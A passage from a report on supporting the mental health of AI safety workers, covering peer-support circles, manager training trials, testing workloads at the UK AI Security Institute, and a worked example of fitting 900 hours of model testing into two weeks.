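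*Colleagues Meeting to Promote and Sustain Satisfaction (COMPASS) Groups for Physician Well-Being* (West, Dyrbye and colleagues, 2021) tested a cheaper form of peer support, which covered the cost of a meal but did not provide trained facilitators or paid time. The trial randomized 125 physicians, and the groups met 12 times over six months. Six months after the last meeting, the share of physicians with burnout had fallen from 50% to 37% in the groups and risen from 41% to 43% in the comparison group. The share with depressive symptoms fell from 47% to 34% in the groups, but the comparison group started at 33% and ended at 34%. Average burnout scores did not differ significantly. The format is easy to copy, but the trial is weak evidence that it reduces depressive symptoms.

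### Running a peer circle

The COMPASS groups are a good model for a regular circle. The American Medical Association's *4 lessons Mayo Clinic learned from group meetings to cut burnout* describes groups of six to ten people who meet for an hour twice a month for half a year. Seven or eight people is a practical number to start with, because the group can still meet when two are away. A fixed end date makes it easier to join and lets members leave without explaining themselves. If the circle is going well after 12 meetings, members can start another round.

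In a small organization, a peer-support circle of seven would include the director, and few people will complain about their workload in front of the person who sets it. Small organizations should therefore share circles, with separate ones for managers. Employers can help by letting people attend during working hours, but should not ask for attendance lists.

One person should run each meeting, mainly to keep time and stop anyone from talking for half of it. Members can take turns, provided that each host follows the same plan:

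| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Each person says briefly how they are, or passes |
| 10–15 | Everyone writes privately about the day's topic |
| 15–45 | The group discusses the topic or one member's problem |
| 45–55 | Members share what has helped them and choose something to try |
| 55–60 | Each person says how they are leaving, and the host closes |

The order follows the sessions in the 2014 trial. The topic should be specific, such as what people do when a project fails or how they answer relatives who ask about AI. Members should ask whether the speaker wants advice before giving any.

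The confidentiality rules can be the same as for a therapy-skills group, with one exception that the host states at the first meeting. If someone's life may be in danger, the group will get help even if that person objects. Members should also decide whether they may bring up something from the meeting when they see each other elsewhere, since many people would not want a colleague to ask about a private matter, such as a divorce, where others can hear.

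An informal circle usually has no clinician on call, so it needs a plan that any member can follow. If someone hints at suicide, the host should ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, since asking doesn't put the idea into their head. If they say yes, the host should ask whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, while another member takes over or ends the meeting. Someone should stay with the person and contact a crisis service with them, or call the person's local emergency services if the danger is immediate. As in a therapy-skills group, hosts need each member's location and an emergency contact in advance. The next day, one agreed person should check in, and the host should talk to someone outside the circle about what happened.

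### Small groups and working groups

Within EA, Jarred Filmer has experimented with peer support groups based on microsolidarity, a way of building communities out of small groups whose members support each other over time. These groups suit people who are looking more for lasting relationships than for a course. They depend heavily on members getting along, so an organizer could let people try two or three meetings before committing. Anyone planning such groups could ask Filmer how many of his groups lasted past the first few months and why the others stopped.

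Some people will avoid anything labeled as support. In the August 2026 forum discussion, someone from another safety-critical industry described working groups where people responsible for similar problems at different organizations met regularly to compare what they were seeing. The groups were meant to solve technical and operational problems, but this person later realized that they had also felt less alone with those problems. One person's recollection is weak evidence of an effect on mental health, but a working group can be worthwhile without one if it helps members avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

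Obvious candidates for working groups in AI safety include people at different organizations who test models for the same dangerous ability, and policy staff who follow the same bill. Members would need to agree on what their employers allow them to share. A working group might relieve the feeling that everything depends on one person. But members who are seriously unwell can easily hide it in meetings that focus on work, so the organizer should still tell everyone where else to find help.

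### Rumination, tired helpers and untreated illness

A circle can make people feel worse if they only go over the same fears together. Psychologists call this co-rumination, and it can bring friends closer while leaving them more anxious or depressed. In AI safety, this will probably happen when a meeting turns into a review of the week's most frightening news. Because the members are well informed, they can't reassure each other that the fears are silly, and they may leave with new ones. The host can keep news out of the opening round and move the discussion from what might happen to what someone will do this week. If several people say they feel worse at the end of two meetings in a row, the circle should change its format or stop.

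The person who starts a circle often books the room, sends the reminders and takes anxious late-night calls, and can burn out too. Rotating hosts spreads the work, and a rule that members don't act as each other's crisis line protects everyone. For anything bigger than one circle, an organization should pay a coordinator. The facilitators in the 2014 trial, who were experienced physicians, had an hour every two weeks to discuss their groups, and volunteers need this at least as much.

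The most serious mistake a coach can make is to treat an illness they aren't qualified to treat. Profiles of coaches in the TBCT cohort listed complex childhood trauma, addiction recovery and disordered eating among their areas of focus. Some coaches have clinical training, and a person in stable recovery may want a coach for other goals. But a client with active addiction or an eating disorder can come to serious physical harm while a well-meaning coach explores their motivation. Before paying for sessions, an employer or funder should ask the coach which problems they turn away, where they send those clients, and who supervises their work. They should also ask when the coach last referred someone, because a coach who has seen a hundred clients and never referred one has probably missed something.

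## Training managers to notice and respond

A therapist or coach can help someone decide to give up a project, but the person's manager has to agree. The manager can also say which tasks matter most, move deadlines and approve leave. Because managers see people's work every week, they may notice that someone is struggling before that person has told anyone.

Hammer, Dimoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Protecting and Promoting Employee Mental Health*, list six things a supervisor can do: offer emotional support, give practical help, set an example, reduce stigma, recognize warning signs and respond to them. Many managers don't think this is their job. In an international survey, *Values and preferences related to workplace mental health programs and interventions*, almost half gave that as a reason for not pointing staff to help. Others said no one had ever asked them. Waiting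 to be asked is a poor plan, because many workers are reluctant to speak up. Hammer and colleagues report that only about half of American workers feel comfortable disclosing a diagnosis at work, and that as many as a third worry that seeking care could hurt them at work.

### Unclear expectations at Constellation

Some AI safety workers report trouble with much more basic parts of management. The Generator Residency is a three-month program at Constellation for people who want to run projects and organizations in the field. A participant in the summer 2026 round wrote that several residents were surprised by how hard some senior people were to work with. Expectations weren't always clear, communication could be poor, and tasks that weren't urgent sometimes got dropped. Some senior people were excellent in an emergency but much less reliable the rest of the time. The participant suspected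 that a high-stakes field rewards people who handle emergencies well and undervalues clear instructions and useful feedback.

This report comes from one observer, who didn't say how many residents or senior colleagues were involved. It gives only the junior side, and some of the senior people may not have been anyone's line manager. The observer also wondered whether other high-pressure fields have the same problems. The account therefore can't show that AI safety has worse managers than other fields, but it is reason enough for a director to ask staff whether they know what they need to finish this week. A junior researcher who has to guess may try to do everything and work long evenings as a result, which therapy won't change.

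### A conversation with a struggling researcher

Hanna, a hypothetical researcher, works at a nonprofit with nine staff, where she tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. She usually delivers drafts on time and argues cheerfully in the Monday meetings. In the past three weeks, she has delivered two drafts late, said almost nothing in the Monday meetings and sent messages at two in the morning.

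Hanna's manager should compare this with her usual habits, since a message at that hour means little from someone who has always worked at night. Two or three recent examples from work are enough. The manager shouldn't look through her social media or ask colleagues to watch her. If Hanna found out, she would have good reason to tell the manager nothing.

The manager should talk with Hanna soon, in private and not as part of a performance review. The manager can begin with what he or she has seen: "Your last two drafts were late and you've been quiet on Mondays, which isn't like you. How are things?" Then the manager should wait for an answer. If Hanna says she is fine, the manager can ask whether anything about the work needs to change and arrange to talk again in two weeks.

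If an employee starts to explain what's wrong, the manager should first tell her what can stay private. For example, the manager could say, "I won't repeat this to the team, but I will get help if your life is in danger, and I may have to tell whoever approves leave that you need some." The rules on what managers must pass on differ between countries, so an employer should check them before promising anything.

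If Hanna says she is sleeping badly and two senior researchers want different things from her, her manager can ask which task takes the most time, what is unclear, and what she would drop if she could. The manager shouldn't suggest a diagnosis or ask about medication or her childhood. Her lack of sleep could come from depression, a sick parent or the conflicting instructions, and the manager can deal with the instructions without knowing the cause. If she hints at suicide, the manager should ask her directly whether she is considering it, stay with her and contact a crisis service with her, as the host of a peer circle would.

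Managers can turn the conversation into a plan by using a simple method from a Swedish trial. The trial's protocol, *Prevention of sick leave at the workplace*, describes training managers to hold problem-solving meetings with employees at risk of sick leave. According to BiotechHunter's *A Problem Solving Intervention Involving Employees at Risk of Sick Leave*, the manager and employee list and rank the problems, think of possible solutions, write a plan and later check whether it worked. This takes about three meetings of 30 to 45 minutes. These steps give a nervous manager a structure to follow, although a protocol can't show whether the method works.

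Under Hanna's plan, the manager might tell both senior researchers that the cyberattack tests come first and postpone her other project by a month. The manager would also show her how to use the therapy budget without going through a manager. They should ask her before taking any work away, because losing her favorite project could feel like a punishment.

After the conversation, Hanna's colleagues need to know only that the other project has a new date. Any written note should record that date and leave out any mention of her sleep. The field is small, so the manager may one day talk to someone who is thinking of hiring Hanna or funding her work, and shouldn't mention the conversation to them either.

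Before the meeting ends, the manager and Hanna should set a time to talk again in a week. The manager should open that meeting by confirming that they have spoken to the senior researchers and moved the deadline, and then ask whether it has helped. If Hanna is no better after two or three weeks, or gets worse sooner, the manager should encourage her to see a doctor and discuss time off.

### Four hours of training in an Australian fire service

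The best-known test of teaching managers to have such conversations is a randomized trial that Milligan-Saville and colleagues published in 2017. They recruited 128 duty commanders in Fire and Rescue New South Wales, each responsible for a group of fire stations. National Elf Service's *Workplace mental health training works* describes the four-hour course, which covered common mental health problems, the commanders' responsibilities and how to talk to staff. Its principles included "Practical help, not psychotherapy", keeping in regular contact, acting early, encouraging people to seek help and arranging the next contact.

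Forty-six commanders took the course and 42 went on a waiting list. The main analysis covered only 25 trained commanders, with 1,233 staff, and 19 on the waiting list, with 733 staff. Reuters' *Workplace mental health training could cut sick leave costs* gives the share of working time that staff lost to work-related sick leave, the kind covered by workers' compensation, in the six months before and after the course:

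| Staff of | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained commanders | 1.56% | 1.28% | −0.28 |
| Commanders on the waiting list | 0.95% | 1.23% | +0.28 |

The published estimate of the benefit is nearly 6.5 hours per employee over six months. A full-time employee works roughly 1,050 hours in that time, so the fall of 0.28 percentage points among trained commanders' staff equals only about 3 hours. The published estimate makes sense only if it also counts the rise in the comparison group.

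Regression to the mean may explain part of the result, because the trained commanders' staff started with far more leave and the two groups ended almost level. If leave rates in successive half-years correlate at 0.6 (an assumption), we can correct for this as in the Mayo Clinic coaching trial:

- Gap at the start: 1.56 − 0.95 = 0.61 points
- Part that would close anyway: 0.61 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.24 points
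- Effect of training: 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32 points

The researchers' two statistical models also gave different results. One showed a significant fall in work-related leave, while the other showed no such fall but did show that staff of trained commanders were less likely to take ordinary sick leave. When the researchers registered the trial with ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, they said they would examine overall sickness absence. Ordinary sick leave rose by a third to half a point in both groups, so overall absence rose slightly even among the trained commanders' staff, though by less than in the comparison group.

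The headline return of about 10 to 1 comes from dividing an estimated saving of AUD 10,152 per manager by a training cost of AUD 1,017. That saving depends on how many people each manager has. In the trial it was about 49, which implies a saving of roughly AUD 32 for each hour of leave avoided. For a manager with four staff, the same effect would be worth

4 × 6.5 hours × AUD 32 ≈ AUD 830

which is less than the cost of the course. AI safety researchers may earn more than firefighters, and the benefit could last longer than six months. But they also probably take much less leave for injuries at work, so a small nonprofit shouldn't expect a tenfold return.

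The course seems to have changed what commanders did, though few of them answered the last survey, six months later. All the trained commanders who replied said they had contacted the last person they managed who was off work with a mental health problem, up from 76% before the course. In the comparison group, 67% said they had. The trained commanders were also still more confident, but their gains in knowledge had faded.

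### What managers learn and what their staff notice

Other research mostly finds that training changes managers far more than it changes their staff. *Effectiveness of training workplace managers* (2018) pooled ten controlled trials. Gayed, Bryan and colleagues (2019) compared 87 managers given an online course called HeadCoach with 123 on a waiting list. Hassard, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based Interactive Training for Managers (Managing Minds at Work)*, randomly assigned 24 English organizations to an online course or a waiting list.

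| Study | Managers | Their staff |
|---|---|---|
| *Effectiveness of training workplace managers* | Better knowledge (*d* = 0.73), attitudes (0.36) and self-reported support for staff (0.59) | No significant effect on symptoms |
| Gayed and colleagues | Better at preventing and responding to problems; confidence rose, but lasted only in those who finished | Distress unchanged |
| Hassard and colleagues | More confident (*d* = 1.0) and better psychological well-being (0.5) | No significant change in well-being (*d* = 0.01) |

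The course that Hassard and colleagues tested is the closest match to what AI safety managers seem to need. Besides conversations about mental health, it covers workload, clear roles and how much control people have over their work. After three months, trained managers rated their own management skills much higher than managers on the waiting list did (*d* = 0.7 to 0.95), but ratings from their staff showed no significant difference. Employers who want to know whether a course has worked should therefore ask the staff.

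Only 58 staff answered the three-month survey, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on their well-being. The paper reports an effect of *d* = 3.1 on managers' knowledge, but the effect is roughly 0.6 when calculated from the difference of 1.7 points and standard deviation of about 3. The paper also reports that staff productivity improved in the comparison group and not in the trained one. However, according to its note on the scale, higher scores mean worse productivity, which would reverse that finding.

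Online courses also depend on managers finding time to complete them. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, only about 37% of managers assigned to HeadCoach completed every module. In the English trial, a fifth to a quarter of those who gave feedback disagreed that the modules were easy to fit in. An employer who buys a stress-prevention course should give managers half a day to complete it.

The Institute for Employment Studies' *Workplace policy and management practices to improve the health of employees* is more favorable. Most of its 11 studies found that support for line managers improved employees' well-being. But some of those programs also changed how people worked, for example by involving them in decisions about their jobs, so training may not explain all of the improvement. It is safer to rely on WHO's finding that training alone has a very small effect on staff.

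The conversation with Hanna could still be worthwhile even though the average effect is small. Most staff in these trials presumably weren't struggling and didn't need such a conversation, and a large benefit to two people will barely change the average across everyone surveyed.

### Mental Health First Aid

Some employers train volunteers from the staff instead. Mental Health First Aid, a short course developed in Australia in 2000, teaches people to recognize mental health problems, give immediate support and point colleagues to professional care. Cochrane's *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health* (2023) reviewed 21 randomized trials with 22,604 participants. Only three compared people's mental health in places with and without the training six to twelve months later. Together they showed no clear difference (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.28),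 and Cochrane rated this evidence as very low certainty. No trial measured whether use of mental health services had increased at six to twelve months, and the review found no published data on harms.

*Mental health first aid training works*, a reply in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, objects that several of these trials measured everyone, whether or not they had received first aid. The objection is fair. If 5% of a workforce received help and their symptoms improved by *d* = 0.5, the average for the whole workforce would improve by only 0.025, which even a large trial would miss. But the fact that a benefit could be hard to detect isn't evidence that there is one.

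Personnel Today reports concerns that employers offer the course as a formality and that it puts pressure on the volunteers. In a team of nine, the volunteer would be everyone's close colleague and probably have no one to hand over to. It would be better to train the managers first, since they can act on what they hear, and to give everyone the name of someone outside the organization to call.

### Courses for AI safety managers

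The easiest management training to find in the field is general. The Management Center's *Managing to Change the World* is a one- or two-day course for managers that costs $250 to $775. The center also sells shorter courses on skills such as giving feedback. People in EA share notes on a nonprofit management book also called *Managing to Change the World*, along with templates for meetings, goals and project plans. *Advice on people management from EA Global* invites managers at EA organizations to meet-ups at the movement's main conferences.

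Training for Good, an EA training organization, once looked into management courses it could offer widely but struggled to find a theme that suited enough managers, according to someone who had discussed it informally with people there. This person's own impression was that managers' problems differ and change over time, so coaching and peer support are a better use of their time than a course. That is plausible for experienced managers, but someone who has never run a one-to-one meeting probably needs a course first.

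Any of these could plausibly improve management, but the trials of mental health training don't show how likely that is. Before buying a course, an employer should ask the provider whether anyone has surveyed the staff of trained managers and compared their answers with those from the staff of managers still waiting for the training. A nonprofit with two managers could send both on the two-day course for at most $1,550, then have them meet managers from other small organizations once a month to discuss real cases with the names removed.

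### Where manager training fails

Training will not make someone want to manage. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) reports that many organizations in the field plan to grow rapidly and often struggle to fill senior management and operations roles. A growing team may make its best researcher a manager because nobody else is available or because managing is the only way to earn more. If that researcher does not want to manage, they may cancel one-to-ones whenever an experiment needs attention. Organizations can avoid this by paying senior researchers as much as managers and letting reluctant managers return to research without losing status. They can also split the role, so the researcher guides the science and someone else handles workload, leave and regular check-ins.

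Managers who care deeply can fail by trying to act as therapists. For *Understanding How Managers Deal With Mental Health at The Workplace*, Schwarz, Schiller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 managers at a large German company after a one-day course. Some felt so responsible for their staff's mental health that it became another source of stress. They worried about going too far, and one compared the task to "driving a car without a license". Those who had had mental health problems themselves, or had dealt with them before, tended to be calmer. All 20 were men who had volunteered for both the course and the interview, so other managers may react differently.

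A manager who talks with an employee every week about the employee's panic attacks may have taken on too much. The employee may put off finding a therapist, and may later find it hard to disagree with someone who decides their pay and knows so much about them. The manager can keep the meetings but return their focus to work, and say plainly that a therapist could better help with the panic attacks. Managers also need someone to consult, such as an outside HR adviser with whom they can discuss a case without naming the employee. If the manager is the founder, staff need another person to approach, perhaps a board member, because the founder may be part of the problem.

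Founders and other managers may need help with their own strain first. *Effectiveness of leader-targeted stress management interventions* pooled trials of stress training for leaders and found that the leaders' mental health improved by 0.38 standard deviations, or 0.21 without the most influential studies. The certainty of this evidence is low.

Organizations may most often waste the training by leaving the workload as it was. The German managers liked their course, and some noticed people talking more openly about mental health afterwards, but they saw no change in how the work was done. Schwarz and colleagues describe managers who become frustrated when they apply everything they learned and their staff burn out anyway. *Long-Term Attitude Change After a Single-Day Manager Training Addressing Mental Health*, a before-and-after study of a one-day course, found that managers still knew more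 a year later, but their own health and working situation hadn't changed.

An organization should therefore decide before the course what its managers may do without asking, such as moving an internal deadline by two weeks, pausing a project or approving three days off. Hanna's manager could then help her the same afternoon. But if the director has promised funders more work than nine people can do, someone else will have to do the work that Hanna drops.

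## Setting workloads and deadlines people can sustain

"AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society" (Financial Times, September 22, 2026) reported that several people at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were on sick leave with stress and seeing counselors. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, another four sources told the newspaper that tight deadlines for testing AI models were affecting staff. SBS adds that the models were about to be released, and that worry about how fast AI was spreading and improving had also led to low morale and burnout at the institute.

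Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* reports another cause of distress from a former AISI employee, who said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Employers can move deadlines and deal with bad managers, but they can't slow down AI, so changes to the job will relieve only part of this distress.

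At the large companies, the complaints were less about schedules. A Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that making AI safer felt like an impossible task, and that many people were quitting or taking sick leave because of their mental health. Part of the strain came from not knowing how others would use the technology. Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI earlier in 2026, did blame the work itself, writing in a post reproduced in Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’* that "the intensive work came with a price". But Pham described the job as helping to create very intelligent systems, so the post is weak evidence about safety teams.

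These accounts don't show how common the problem is. The sources are mostly anonymous, and "several" could mean three people or ten. The institute had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Nobody compared AISI's sick leave with that of other government bodies.

None of the three accounts includes a reply from AISI about stress, and an AISI spokesperson who spoke to the trade publication ITPro that month was discussing access to new models. About two weeks before the Financial Times story, the Cabinet Office called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million for it in October. That could pay for more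 testers, but a large budget doesn't show that the current ones have enough time.

### Hours, on-call rotas and protected time

Very little is public about the hours people work at AI safety organizations. The official statements about AISI cover money and access to models. Staff accounts describe tight schedules and exhaustion, but don't mention weekly hours, an on-call rota or whether anyone had scheduled time away from testing. This isn't enough to tell whether AISI's policies are bad or whether managers ignore good ones when a release is close.

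Publication dates are a poor measure of how long testing takes. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, but testing may have begun well before the announcement.

An organization can get better information about its own workloads by checking how many hours people worked in the final week before each of its last three big deadlines, how many people worked at the weekend, and how much leave they postponed. For protected time, it should count how many of the promised research or training days people took. A policy that gives everyone Friday afternoons for their own research doesn't help if the team regularly has to spend them testing models.

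On-call duty needs the same check. Eight testers who share it equally are each on call one week in eight. If only three of them can handle an urgent question about cyberattacks, those three are each on call one week in three for such questions, even if the team's rota divides duty equally among all eight. Training two more people would bring that down to one week in five.

### Assessing the job with the Management Standards

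The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes a method for finding the causes of stress in a job. Its Management Standards cover six areas:

| Area | What it covers | A question for a team that tests AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Workload, work patterns and the work environment | How many hours did the last release really take? |
| Control | How much say people have in the way they do their work | Can testers change the order of the tests or drop a pointless one? |
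| Support | Encouragement and resources from managers and colleagues | Who takes over if a tester is ill in the second week? |
| Relationships | Conflict and unacceptable behavior | Can a junior tester disagree with a senior one safely? |
| Role | Whether people understand their job and its parts fit together | Who decides that testing is finished? |
| Change | How the organization handles and communicates change | How soon do testers hear that a model will arrive early, late or not at all? |

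The standards aren't law, but British employers must legally assess the risk of stress at work, and those with five or more workers must write the assessment down. HSE offers a free 35-question questionnaire on the six areas. In a team of eight, the answers could identify people, so a conversation led by someone from outside the team is safer.

The conversation should start with facts, such as the hours worked for the last release, and then go through the six areas to find which ones caused trouble. The team picks one or two causes it can do something about and, for each, writes down the change, who will make it and when. After the next release, it checks whether each change happened and whether it helped. Each plan therefore has to be specific enough to check, such as having the team lead tell testers about every new model within a day of hearing about it, rather than a plan to "improve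 communication."

The complaints in the Financial Times fit several of these areas. Tight testing schedules are a problem of demands, and also of control if testers can't influence them. A toxic culture comes under relationships and perhaps support. The DeepMind employee's impossible task may partly be a problem of role, since nobody can finish a job defined as making AI safe. A manager could instead define the job as running 40 specific tests and reporting the results by the 14th, so that the tester knows when the day's work is over, even if they still fear what AI will do.

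### Nine hundred hours of testing in two weeks

Suppose that a developer plans to release a model in two weeks and that the full set of safety tests takes 900 hours. The testing body has eight testers who work 40 hours a week:

8 testers × 40 hours × 2 weeks = 640 hours

The team is 260 hours short. If nobody changes the plan, each tester has to work about 56 hours a week to finish. That is probably legal in the UK, but the legal limit is a poor guide to what people can sustain. The limit is an average of 48 hours a week, normally over 17 weeks, and workers can opt out of it. Even without opting out, a team could work 56-hour weeks for eight of those 17 weeks if they worked 40-hour weeks for the rest.

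The director has three alternatives to overtime:

| Option | Hours available | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 900 | Tired testers may overlook a dangerous result, and some may be too exhausted for the next model |
| A third week | 960 | None from the testing itself if the developer waits; otherwise 260 hours of tests happen after release |
| Four borrowed testers | 960, before training | Newcomers may make mistakes, and their own projects lose 320 hours |
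| A smaller test scope | 640 | The team leaves out 29% of the planned testing |

The third week is the best option if the developer agrees to delay the release. Otherwise, users get the model after 640 hours of testing, just as they would with a smaller scope. The extra week still has some value, because the developer can fix a problem that testers find on day 18, but by then people may have been misusing the model for days.

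The four borrowed testers help less than the table suggests. If each needs 10 hours of briefing and takes up 5 hours of an experienced tester's time, the team loses 60 hours and has exactly 900 left. If training takes any longer or one person is off sick, the team is short again. Borrowing works much better if the four have tested a model with the team before.

If the team has to reduce the scope, it should do so on the first day. It can keep the tests whose results could stop the release and drop those that would add little information, such as a test that the previous model passed easily and the new one will almost certainly pass too. A team that refuses to choose may have to drop whatever is left on the last night, which could be the most important test. The final report should list what the team left out, so that readers don't assume an untested danger is absent.

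All of these figures are too optimistic, because nobody tests for 40 hours in a 40-hour week. If meetings, email and other duties take 8 hours, each tester has 32 left:

- Two weeks, eight testers: 512 hours
- Three weeks, eight testers: 768 hours
- Two weeks, twelve testers: 768 hours
- Three weeks, ten testers: 960 hours

Neither a third week nor four borrowed testers is now enough alone. The director could take the third week and either borrow two people, which leaves 60 hours for training them, or drop 132 hours of tests. Canceling most meetings should come first, because it could free up to 128 hours over two weeks with little or no loss of safety.

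The director also needs to know whether the shortage will last a fortnight or is permanent. If a new model arrives every four weeks, the eight testers have 1,024 hours for each one, enough to do the 900 hours of work with a little time left for research, training and leave. If one arrives every three weeks, they have 768 hours and fall 132 hours further behind each time. Better planning can't close that gap, so the body needs either a permanently smaller set of tests or at least ten testers, plus more to cover holidays and illness.

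### Wellbeing programs compared with better jobs

Many people who study workplace stress argue that employers should change the job instead of treating the worker. Three studies often cited for this view support it to different degrees.

Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024) used a survey of 46,336 British workers in 233 organizations. On several measures, workers who had taken part in programs such as resilience training, mindfulness or wellbeing apps were no better off than those who hadn't.

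An earlier version, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023), used 2018 survey data on 27,919 workers in 143 workplaces. Fleming matched each participant with a nonparticipant in the same organization who was similar in age, job level, working hours and other respects. About 24% of workers had taken part in at least one program, but only 4% had taken resilience or stress-management training, and they scored slightly worse than their matches. Volunteering was the only activity linked to better well-being, but that may be because happier people are more likely to volunteer.

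The survey collected all its data at one point in time, so it can't show who was already struggling before joining a program. If stressed workers sign up for mindfulness and it brings them up to their colleagues' level, the program will look useless. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre thinks this kind of selection explains the small negative results. Fleming tried to account for it by comparing people with similar levels of work stress, and still found no clear benefit. But the questions about stress and programs covered the same 12 months, so some of the stress may have come after the program. Among those who said work stress had definitely made them unwell, participants in most of the programs scored slightly higher than nonparticipants, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

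Better-designed research has had similar results, at least for general wellness programs. Fleming cites a randomized trial by Jones and colleagues that found few benefits, and a similar study by Song and Baicker that found none for well-being. In Jones's trial, the people who used the program were mostly healthy already.

Fleming's results give reason to doubt that an app will help an overworked team. They don't justify cutting a therapy budget, because he studied programs meant to keep people well and left out treatment for people who are ill.

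The same survey linked poor well-being most strongly to bullying and unrealistic time pressure. People who understood their duties and had some choice in how to do them reported much better well-being. These results fit the Management Standards well, but they have the same weakness as the results on programs. Someone who is depressed may judge the same deadline more harshly than a healthy colleague, and Fleming didn't measure what happened when an employer moved a deadline.

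Panagioti and colleagues did look at changes to the job. In *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (2017), they pooled 19 controlled studies with 1,550 physicians:

| Kind of intervention | Reduction in burnout (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| Aimed at the organization | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| Aimed at the physician | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.32 |

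The overall effect equals about 3 points on the 54-point emotional exhaustion scale. Organizational interventions, such as lighter schedules, had more than twice the effect of individual ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

This is the best of the three studies for the claim, but researchers tested changing the job and training the physicians in separate trials in different places, rather than randomly assigning hospitals to one or the other. The hospitals willing to change their schedules may have differed in other ways. Physicians also knew their shifts had become shorter, which may have affected how they answered questions about burnout.

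Other reviews of physician burnout mostly agree. In *Contribution of a positive psychology-based conceptual framework in reducing physician burnout*, six of the ten studies with favorable results changed the system and four targeted the physician, although the review included more studies that targeted the physician. *Factors Associated With Burnout and Stress in Trainee Physicians*, which covers 48 studies and 36,266 trainees, found burnout or stress about twice as likely among those who reported poor working conditions. But *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors* describes mixed results from changing only the organization. Another review, summarized in *Occupational Burnout Syndrome in Polish Physicians*, found that organizational and individual approaches can both help and suggested combining them.

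The third study, *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), tested a much bigger change: a four-day week with no pay cut. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. The organizations first reorganized their work to make it more efficient, then tried the shorter week for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved. None of this happened at 12 comparison companies. People whose own hours fell the most improved the most, and better sleep and less fatigue explained part of the gain.

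But the organizations chose to take part, and a company that volunteers for a four-day week probably has work that can fit into four days and managers who care about workload. Twelve comparison companies are too few to rule out that these traits explain the results. Employees rated their own health, and many presumably hoped to keep their extra day off. The study also can't separate the effects of the shorter week from those of the reorganization that came before it.

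For the testing team, the reorganization may matter more. On a four-day week of 32 hours, eight people would work 512 hours in two weeks instead of 640. That equals the time they spend testing on a five-day schedule, so the team would have to eliminate every meeting and email to avoid losing testing time, which few teams could do. A team that is already 132 hours short on every model should cut its meetings and use the time for testing before it considers a shorter week.

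Based on these studies, changing the job probably reduces burnout more than a wellness program does. They don't show that it works better than therapy for someone with depression, and none of them included AI safety organizations. The decision in the testing example depends little on these studies, because a resilience course would take up testers' time and the team would still have to find the same 260 hours.

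### When someone else sets the release date

A body like AISI doesn't control its own workload. Developers decide when to release a model, and AISI tests it beforehand only because they have agreed to let it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes these agreements as voluntary. If a testing body insists on a third week, the developer may release the model anyway.

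Events in September 2026 show how little notice such a body may get. Early that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 22, the same day as the Financial Times story, Anthropic launched one new model and OpenAI launched two. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had reportedly asked the companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. By October, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI had received all three September 22 models for testing, a team like the one in the example would have faced 2,700 hours of work at once. Without them, the team might have set aside time for tests it couldn't run.

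Hospitals have a similar problem because they can't schedule emergencies, and the review of interventions for medical doctors argues that this limits what organizational changes can achieve. But hospitals still decide how many doctors are on a shift and when those doctors go home. Similarly, a testing body can't move the release date, but it can change the 900 hours. It can decide how many tests it runs, in what order, with how many people, and how long they rest afterwards.

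A sensible approach is to agree on a core set of tests that the team can finish in two weeks without overtime. Eight testers who each have 32 hours a week can spend at most 512 hours on the tests in that time, so planning for 450 would leave some room for illness. The team runs the core tests on every model and adds others when it has more time. Automation can make the core set cover more. AISI's red team, which tries to get models to misbehave, already uses an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of questions, though people still have to judge the answers.

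With a smaller set of tests, the team may miss a danger it would otherwise have checked for, and people will ask why nobody checked. Testers know this, which is probably one reason they work late. The director should therefore approve the list of skipped tests in writing and send it to the developer and the responsible minister before release. They may decide to wait or pay for more testers. If they do neither, they are accountable for that decision and its risk, and testers who went home on time are not to blame.

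The body can also ask for changes to the agreements. Four weeks' notice of each model would help even if the testing period stayed at two weeks, because the director could borrow people and train them in advance. A minimum testing period would help more, but developers in a race have less reason to accept it. AISI's best argument is probably that developers benefit from the testing too. Its red team shares its findings with companies, which use them to strengthen their safeguards.

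Some overtime will still happen. If the eight testers in the example cover the 260-hour gap themselves, the employer owes each of them 32.5 hours of time off, or about four days. The director should schedule those days before testing starts and keep them even if another model arrives.

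## Designing leave and the return to work

A few days off after a rushed release compensate for the overtime. People also need holidays that won't be cancelled for a release, and some will need weeks of sick leave. Leave does little good if people don't take it or if they come back to all the work they left undone, so an employer has to plan for both the leave and the return.

### Ordinary holiday

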